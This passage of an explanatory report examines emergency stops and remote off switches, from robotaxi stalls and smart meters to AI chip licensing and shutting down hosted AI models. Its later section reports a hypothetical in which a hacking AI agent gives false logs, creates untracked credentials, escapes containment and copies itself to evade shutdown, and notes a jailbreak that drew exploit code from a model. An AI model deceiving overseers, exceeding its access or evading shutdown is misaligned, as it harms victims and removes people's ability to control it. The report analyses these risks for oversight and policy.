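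Regular practice would help, and it need not sacrifice much efficiency. At Yokkaichi, the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. If operators ran the column by hand one day a month, the annual saving would fall only to about 38.7%. With four crews on 12-hour shifts, each would get six practice shifts a year. Each change of control would also test whether the disconnect still works. This drill would be much harder to justify for a process that people cannot hold steady by hand, but a human crew is not a suitable fallback for such a process anyway.

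An automatic fallback controller can become outdated. If the AI has moved the process to a different temperature or flow, a control loop tuned for the old conditions may make the level it controls swing. Replacing a valve or pump can have the same effect. Someone has to keep retuning and testing the controller even though it is idle nearly all the time, and a plant short of money may skip that work.

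Finally, the cost of a stop affects how readily people use it. By the break-even calculation used for AI monitors, a $1 million stop that would prevent a $100 million accident is worthwhile once the chance of a real hazard passes 1%. Few people would shut down a refinery over a 1% chance of a hazard, especially if managers will ask about the lost million and nobody can show that an accident was coming. If the crew can disconnect the AI for $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and a mistaken stop is easier to explain. Even then, operators may hesitate, as those at Yokkaichi did when they phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

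### Robots that fall and aircraft that cannot stop

Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm engages its brakes, which hold it still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground releases about 620 joules as it falls, as much energy as a 10 kg weight dropped from just over 6 metres. A person it landed on would absorb only some of that energy, but pressing the emergency stop to protect a colleague could still injure that colleague.

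The stop categories for machines don't fit a legged robot that has to balance very well. Category 0 makes it fall. Category 2 would let it keep balancing, but isn't allowed for an emergency stop button. That leaves category 1, in which the robot would crouch or lie down before it loses power. This takes time and requires a working balance controller. As in other category 1 stops, that controller should be simpler than the AI, though it would still rely on the same legs, motors and battery.

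Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails are another option. They could hold up a robot standing squarely on both feet, but one in mid-step would topple stiffly. Keeping people at least the robot's height away would protect them from either kind of fall, but it would also rule out much of the work beside people that companies want such robots to do.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists the international standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put completion around mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the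 public, and will not cover homes and hospitals, where a falling robot could land on someone less able to get out of the way.

Aircraft are harder still to stop safely, because their nearest safe state is on the ground. A drone with four rotors drops if its motors stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft can glide but needs somewhere to land. Disconnecting an aircraft's AI is therefore safe only if something else can fly the aircraft, perhaps for hours. The Global Hawk's response to a lost monitoring signal was to fly back and land, and this kind of stop needs a working autopilot throughout. A flight termination system needs no autopilot because it destroys the aircraft, but that makes sense only when the people on the ground are in more danger than anything on board.

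### Cars halted in traffic

A car can brake to a standstill within seconds, but the braking itself can hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a September 2026 TechCrunch report, based on US workplace injury data, that counted dozens of injuries in a year among test drivers at Waymo and its competitor Zoox. Sudden stops caused many of the sprains and whiplash injuries. Contractors at Zoox also described software shutdowns that stopped the car abruptly. The figures cover employees during testing, so they don't show how often passengers suffer such injuries.

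Developers of self-driving cars call the stop a "minimal risk" manoeuvre. The car usually either stops in its lane or pulls over to the side, and either can be the wrong choice.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and came to a stop. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb to get it out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and that the company eventually stopped operating.

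The Cruise car had already stopped, which was the safest state available, when it moved again. Requiring a car to stay put after any collision until a person has checked around it would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave some cars blocking a lane after a minor scrape. Software could decide case by case whether to move, but it would have to identify correctly what the car had hit, and the Cruise software got this wrong.

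When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

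Waymo's data recorded 1,593 stoppages, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stoppages, not cars, since only about 800 cars were in the area and some stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

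Each car followed a cautious rule that works well when one car is confused at one junction. The rule failed because the power cut confused hundreds of cars at once. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The 1,593 stoppages took place over about 11 hours, or about 145 an hour. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says resolving such a stall takes about 20 minutes on average, according to GSMinfo. If each stoppage had occupied one assistant for that long, an average of 48 would have been busy at any time. A peak 45% above that average would have occupied all 70, even if they had all been on duty and no other city had needed them. Above that level, requests would have arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and a queue would have grown.

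The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee waited on hold for 53 minutes. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said the law allows 30 seconds. If a kill path depends on a phone call to the company, the emergency that prompts the call may also tie up the line.

Waymo was slow to stop the service altogether. At 4 p.m. it was still telling reporters that its cars were serving the city, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that it paused at 6 p.m. The mayor had texted the chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine 14 minutes before the pause. Waymo later explained that its procedure was to let passengers finish their trips and that the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had been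 too optimistic. Those are reasonable grounds for waiting. But most of the harm from waiting fell on the ambulance's patient and other road users, so Waymo would have underestimated it by counting only its own losses.

Pausing the service did not clear the streets either, because cars that had stopped taking passengers still needed somewhere to go. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing them might mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which software that treats each car independently can't easily do. About a dozen Waymo cars were trapped in a similar jam after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and some were stuck so long that they ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A car with a flat battery can't respond to a command to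 move, and tow trucks had to remove several.

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce false stops and the load on remote staff. It also means fewer human checks, so a car that misreads a junction is more likely to drive into it. Waymo has not disclosed how often remote assistants corrected the cars' mistakes and how often they simply agreed with the cars, so it is unclear whether the change is an improvement.

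### The Wuhan robotaxi stall

The largest known stall of 2026 happened without a power cut. On the evening of 31 March, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

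Leaving the car was dangerous too. One passenger told reporters he had sat in the middle of an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides, and the car's emergency call button was useless. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that after nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he still didn't dare get out. A driver approaching at 80 km/h needs about 75 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking. Police said nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped robotaxis that had been rear-ended by other vehicles.

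Nobody has officially explained the cause beyond the "system failure" that police cited the next morning. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had published details. There are at least two unofficial accounts:

- NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary investigation found that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data.
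- An article on the news site 凤凰網, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped in place as a precaution.

The account of the engineers' order is more specific and cites two established news organisations, but it is second-hand. The other account gives no source for its explanation. In the first account, someone inside the company caused the false stop, while in the second, a single fault triggered a stop on silence across much of the fleet. In both, the cars treated standing still as the safe state, wherever they were.

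The stall lasted a few hours, but Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences anywhere in China until they had completed a safety review in late June. The service returned to three districts of Wuhan on 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The suspension had lasted about 1,500 times as long as the worst wait, which was two hours. For a company in this position, the most serious consequence of a false stop may be losing permission to operate, which the formula for a single stop leaves out.

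In June, officials completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard that requires a self-driving system to control the car sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that lost contact on an elevated road would have to find a safer place to stop if it could. That would have helped if a lost connection caused the Wuhan stall. It would not necessarily prevent an authorised engineer from ordering a whole fleet to stop in its lanes, because the cars would still be in contact and obeying a genuine command.

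## Remote off switches held by insiders, manufacturers and governments

If Baidu's engineers did halt the robotaxis in Wuhan, they could do it without forging a message or stealing a password, because the company had given them authority over its cars. Authentication keeps outsiders from sending a stop order, but an authorized person can still send one by mistake, out of spite or to win a commercial dispute. A single order from a fleet account can halt every machine connected to that account.

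### Electricity meters

*Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines what remote off switches could mean for a whole country. Energy companies were starting to install smart electricity meters with a remote off switch. Britain alone planned to replace 47 million meters, according to a summary of the same title on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2010). The switch was mainly for collecting debts. A British supplier often needed a court order and a home visit to move a customer who didn't pay onto a prepayment tariff. With the new meters, it could do this from the office.

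In their hypothetical worst case, an attacker takes over the central computer that controls the meters and orders all of them to cut the supply, then to change their cryptographic keys so that the energy company can't switch them back on. Electricians have to go from house to house and bypass the meters by hand. People die of cold, of failed medical equipment, or of electric shock when they try the bypass themselves. The attackers they considered ranged from a hostile state to a blackmailer or a disgruntled former employee.

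The damage from such an attack grows faster than the number of meters switched off, because all the affected homes wait for the same electricians. Suppose the electricians can restore 200,000 homes a day. If an attacker cuts off 4 million homes, the work takes 20 days and the average home waits 10, for a total of 40 million days without power across all homes. If the attacker cuts off 8 million, the work takes 40 days and the average wait is 20, so the total is four times as high, at 160 million.

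An emergency "on" switch in every home could counter a remote shutoff, but people who hadn't paid would use it too. Anderson and Fuloria point to a compromise already common on prepayment meters, a button that releases about 20 kilowatt-hours of extra electricity. That would last two and a half days in a home that uses 8 kilowatt-hours a day. The button would help in an attack only if the attacker couldn't reprogram it remotely.

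They also considered letting each meter accept orders from any of Britain's six main suppliers. If someone stole one company's key, its customers could register with another company, which would restore their supply. But a thief with any one company's key could use the same procedure to take over the meters of all the other companies' customers. To prevent this, the system could require two companies, or a company and the regulator, to approve each takeover, and the regulator's equipment could normally limit takeovers to a few thousand a day. That limit would also slow recovery, since moving 4 million customers to a new supplier at 5,000 a day would take more than two years. Someone would need the power to lift the limit in an emergency, and that person's key would then become a target for attackers.

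Anderson and Fuloria's most useful suggestion is to reduce the need for the off switch. In a shortage, a supplier could raise the price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting people off. Customers with batteries would use them, and others could keep their power and pay more. An attacker could still abuse this by setting a tariff high enough to quickly use up the credit on prepayment meters. For unpaid bills, they recommend about 14 days' notice before a meter changes to prepayment. The delay costs the supplier little because a debt is not an emergency, and the notices would reveal a mass attack days before anyone lost power.

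A remote off switch in electricity meters saves the supplier money on debt collection but exposes the whole country to the risk of a blackout. In their companion paper, *On the security economics of electricity metering*, Anderson and Fuloria contrast the utility's wish to disable any meter with the interests of a prudent state. In the cases that follow, too, one party benefits from the switch and others are harmed.

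### An insider at a car dealership

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted cars with a device that let its staff disable the starter or sound the horn over the internet when a buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010, more than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. Some missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old former employee in March and charged him with felony breach of computer security.

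The dealership had closed the man's account when it laid him off, but police said he got in with a former colleague's password. Schneier on Security's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010), quoting *Wired*, reports that he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the device and began working through it alphabetically. He reached only about a tenth of them because he was working by hand. A simple program could probably have disabled them all in minutes.

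The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) says that people at first blamed a system failure, as the engineers at Petro Rabigh did after the first Triton shutdown. The immobilisations ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. An owner whose car won't start can't tell a forged stop from a flat battery, and only someone who can see the whole fleet can spot the pattern.

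The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have a login. If one login in 1,000 is misused in any year, a company with 50 logins has about a 5% chance of an incident each year. Cancelling unneeded logins lowers that chance but not the damage from an incident, which depends on how many cars one login can disable. A dealer with 1,100 cars probably never needs to disable more than a handful in a day, so a daily limit would have barely affected Texas Auto Center's normal business.

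The device sensibly disabled the starter, which keeps a parked car from starting but shouldn't stop a moving one, so the worst result for most owners was a lost day. If it had cut the engine instead, anyone with the same password could have stopped cars on a motorway.

### Solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. From 15 November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact a supplier. Borncity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that the message said the model wasn't permitted in the USA, the UK or Pakistan. Owners in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica reported shutdowns too.

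Deye disputes much of this. It told heise online, for the article *Photovoltaics*, that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled any of them. It said each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and that the check had failed without human involvement. Deye also said its contracts forbid distributors to sell models in the US that lack the safety certification required there.

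Others thought the cause was a dispute over sales territory. Deye makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark. Sol-Ark had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018, according to Borncity, and had gone to court over Deye-branded units sold by other dealers. It blamed unauthorised sales and said it had no control over what Deye did. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which compete with Sol-Ark, said the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements. If so, certification can't have been the only reason.

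The incident shows that Deye had built a check into its inverters that could stop them in people's homes, and that it did stop some. It doesn't show that anyone at Deye sent a shutdown command, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many inverters stopped. Either way, owners who hadn't signed the distribution contract lost power because somebody else broke it. A reader who commented on Borncity's article claimed to have gone 16 days in Costa Rica without electricity or running water before Deye supplied an unlocking code. No one has verified that account, but this could easily happen to a house with no grid connection.

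If enough inverters stop together, even people without solar panels could lose power. In a 2025 Reuters report republished by TechCentral, experts said that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. The figure may reflect the continental grid's fast reserves, which cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese producers, estimates that Chinese-made inverters handle over 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. An attacker would need to stop at most 2% of that capacity in full sun to remove 3 to 4 gigawatts, but would remove nothing at night. Three gigawatts is the full output of 600,000 home systems of 5 kilowatts each.

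Reuters also reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries, which could bypass the firewalls that utilities use to block direct contact with the manufacturer. The claim rests on two unnamed people, who didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the finding. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so the government could gain control of a manufacturer's off switch. That makes a deliberate mass shutdown possible in a war or a serious crisis, but the Deye case isn't an example of one.

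Outsiders may also be able to take over the manufacturer's access. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes a flaw that a security researcher reported to AP Systems, another inverter maker, in November 2025. Its possible consequences included a coordinated shutdown of large numbers of inverters. The researcher estimated that the break-in took an hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. This is one person's estimate about one product, but it suggests that manufacturers will have less time to fix such flaws before someone else finds them.

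### Buses in Oslo

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside radio signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access the control system for its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and used this connection for diagnostics and software updates. Ruter said Yutong could therefore, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable.

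Some news reports went further than Ruter's findings. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter demonstrated that Yutong had access to the buses and inferred that Yutong could use it to stop one, but did not report stopping a bus this way. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems were not particularly well concealed, though one would expect a secret back door to be.

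Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. The list of unconnected systems omits the battery, which was Ruter's concern, and a bus can't move without battery power. But Yutong's claim about updates contradicts Ruter's inference. Trying to disable a bus through an update, with both companies watching, could settle the question.

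Ruter's response was cheaper than replacing its buses. All outside contact with the bus's critical systems passes through one point, so a firewall there can cut the bus off from the manufacturer. Ruter can also delay an incoming update long enough to examine it. The VDL bus didn't have this problem because it couldn't receive updates over the air, so every fix requires a technician.

Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises a letter of May 2026 in which the transport secretary wrote that technicians in Britain also update Yutong buses in workshops, not remotely. About 600 of England's 30,000 buses are Yutongs. Workshop updates let the operator control what software is installed, but a dangerous software flaw will take longer to fix across the fleet. That trade-off seems worthwhile for buses that return to a depot every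 night. Sustainable Bus points out that other makers' new buses accept updates over the air, so the risk isn't limited to Chinese buses.

### Switching off AI chips

The owners of the cars, inverters and buses didn't want anyone else to be able to stop their machines. But some people want a government or manufacturer to be able to stop advanced AI chips. A government can order a company on its own territory to shut down an AI model, but such an order won't stop chips that smugglers have taken abroad.

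*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is a promising point of control. Large AI systems need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. Unlike software, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to supply and regulators can count. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. That warning applies especially to a switch that could stop other people's computers.

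Proposals to control chips after sale often mix up three functions. A location check determines where a chip is. A licence lets the chip run for a limited time and must be renewed. A remote disable function stops the chip on command.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a location check that relies on trusted servers at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up,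 so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Malaysia unless someone extracts its secret key and uses it to reply from a machine in Malaysia.

A missing reply to a location check is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken or unplugged. If the check wrongly suggests that a chip has moved, the owner has to answer questions or admit an inspector, but the chip keeps working in the meantime. An attacker can't use the check to force a stop unless somebody connects its result to an off switch.

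Licensing would be a form of stop on silence, with a time-out measured in weeks. The chip would contain the issuer's public key and a counter or clock that the owner can't reset. The issuer would sign a licence that identifies the chip and sets how long it may run. The chip would check the signature, run until the time is up, and then slow down or stop unless it had received a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

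Suppose each chip needs a licence that lasts 30 days, and its owner renews it when ten days remain. If the issuer learns that a chip has been diverted and refuses to renew its licence, the chip runs for another 10 to 30 days, or 20 on average. If the issuer's own computers fail, honest users' chips all keep running for ten days. After that, about 5% of all chips stop each day until none are running. Longer licences give hospitals and data centres more protection against the issuer's failures, but they give smugglers the same extra time. Refusing to renew a 30-day licence is also far too slow to halt an AI system that is already doing harm.

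A remote disable command would act quickly, but only on chips that can receive it. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet or block the command. An honest customer is more likely to leave the connection open, so the command would work better on honest customers' chips than on the smuggled chips it is meant to disable.

The two designs also fail differently under attack. Someone who steals the key that signs licences could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, but couldn't use it to stop anyone else's. To force a stop, an attacker would have to keep the issuer from renewing licences for more than ten days, which would give customers time to notice. With a stolen key to a remote disable function, an attacker could stop every chip within reach at once. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent, not counting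 losses from its users' interrupted work.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It notes that Nvidia's processors are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares a kill switch in a chip to a remote control that a dealership keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

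Texas Auto Center kept a remote off switch on the cars it sold, and someone with a borrowed password eventually used that switch for his own purposes. This supports Nvidia's case against such switches. The argument about meters also supports it, because one compromised key could turn a routine commercial function into a national emergency.

Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper chip, is less convincing. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving officials a way to read them. Nvidia says researchers found fundamental flaws in it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is closer to a stop command failing than to an attacker forging one. It suggests that smugglers might get round a badly designed licence, but is little evidence that hackers could use the licence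 to shut down a hospital's scanner.

One reply to the single-point-of-failure argument is that chip owners already rely on a few keys. A manufacturer signs the software that runs inside its chips, so a thief with the signing key could issue an update that disables them. Anderson and Fuloria made the same point about meters, which need a vendor's key for upgrades in any case. Nvidia can answer that a data centre decides when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first, whereas a remote command would take effect without the data centre's approval. This answer works against a disable function, but it is weaker against a licence that owners load themselves and barely applies to a location check.

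Another reply is that the objection largely concerns controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". Lawmakers could require an openly documented mechanism and limit it to the most advanced data-centre chips, leaving out medical scanners and cars. Openness would let outside researchers look for flaws, as Anderson and Fuloria recommended for meters. But it wouldn't give the buyer control, and a foreign buyer may object to a publicly documented American off switch as much as to a secret one.

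Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure such buyers. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company published its statement after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips. This motive doesn't make the technical argument wrong, but it suggests that a switch can cost the manufacturer sales even if nobody ever uses it, since customers who fear one may buy elsewhere, as some utilities are now doing with inverters.

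Nvidia has a strong case against a command that can disable many chips at once. The case against licences is less clear-cut and depends on how long they last and who issues them. Nvidia seems to have since changed its view of location checks. At the end of November 2026, it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its chip-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

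### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, focuses on the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists three main provisions. The Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips, manufacturers would have to report credible signs of diversion, and the department would study further safeguards. None of these would require a kill switch, although the study could lead to proposals for one.

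The sponsors argue that export controls mean little if the government can't tell where chips go after the first sale. They have good evidence of smuggling. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth. Smugglers typically sell through a shell company in a third country, which then disappears. A location check would show that the chips had moved even after the company was gone. It would not stop the chips, though, and the case for a mechanism that could is much less settled.

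The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, as it has every year for half a century.

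Location checks are also further along technically than licences or remote disabling. They rely on an identity feature that modern AI chips already have, and Transformer reports successful demonstrations with Nvidia's H100. Licences and remote disabling remain proposals for Nvidia's chips, which the company says contain no kill switch. If Congress later wants more than location checks, it could require a chip to pass one before its licence is renewed. A false reading could then stop the chip rather than just prompt a visit from an inspector.

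## Kill switches for hosted AI models and their data centres

Turning off a chip halts whatever is running on it, but there are usually easier ways to stop an AI model. Most people use advanced models as a hosted service, sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop a model by refusing those requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single red button exists, because a powerful AI system runs across many machines. Several organisations control different things the system needs, and each can interrupt it in a different way.

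### From one account to the power supply

The narrowest stop blocks one customer. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest this for a criminal who misuses a commercial model, since the company can restrict that person's access or filter the network addresses sending the requests. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more organisations then have to coordinate.

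*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a six-rung ladder of possible responses to an out-of-control AI. The first rung, detection and monitoring, stops nothing by itself. The table below lists the other five, with an added row for single accounts and an added column for side effects.

| Level | Who controls it | What else stops | Why it might fail |
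|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer or cloud company | The customer's legitimate work | The user opens another account |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Developer or cloud company | Other programs that use them | The agent has some that nobody knows about |
| Model | Developer | Every customer's use of that model | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Facility | Data-centre operator | Every other service in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
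| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | All the building's traffic | One missed connection keeps it online |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Everything on site without backup power | Generators and batteries keep it running |

The broader levels matter when the narrower ones fail. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. It has created so many credentials that nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The original developer can't switch it off either, because the licence gives it no control over the firm's version or the machines it runs on. Someone would have to ask the data centre's operator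 to shut it down, and the operator may want a court order first.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might have to cut the power: the developer may refuse to act, be unable to act, have lost control of its own monitoring and credentials, or be stuck in an argument about whether the AI is out of control at all. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people involved, so, as with sensors under attack, odds calculated by assuming independent faults don't apply.

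Cutting the power would not be quick in any case. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough today, and that the realistic route is through the courts. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an escaped copy could be at any of many smaller, less visible sites. If it could copy itself to a new site faster than people could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing.

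### The June 2026 suspension

The first US government order against particular AI models led to a much broader stop than the order required. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

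At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter used export-control powers to order the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

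The government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the jailbreak came from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

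If Anthropic is right, this was close to a false stop, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic is the main source for that claim, and it had a product to defend. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders can't compare the government's reasons with the company's tests.

Anthropic's other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, but not every business could switch to them that Friday night. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and customer services that called the suspended models. Software set to adopt the newest model automatically was especially exposed. Greenberg Traurig's article of the same title advised companies to check their contracts, data rules and validation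 procedures before sending the work to another model. A company that had already done so could have switched in minutes.

None of these accounts estimates customers' losses. The losses were probably modest, because few businesses would have depended on a model that had been out for three days. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would have done much more damage.

On 26 June the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Shutting off access had taken a few hours, and most users then waited about 18 days to get it back.

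The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing cooperation and new proposals. It promised to:

- give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
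- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now rejects harmless requests more often in ordinary coding work, which still affects customers every day, long after the suspension ended.

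The suspension was so broad because Anthropic could block an account or a whole model, but its systems could not identify the group of people the order concerned. Collecting proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of users would intrude heavily on their privacy, and it still might not work for business customers, because a verified American company can pass on requests from foreign employees and automated programs. The National Law Review notes that the controls could cover those too. A more practical switch might have kept a few verified organisations connected, as the government eventually allowed for Mythos 5.

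### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

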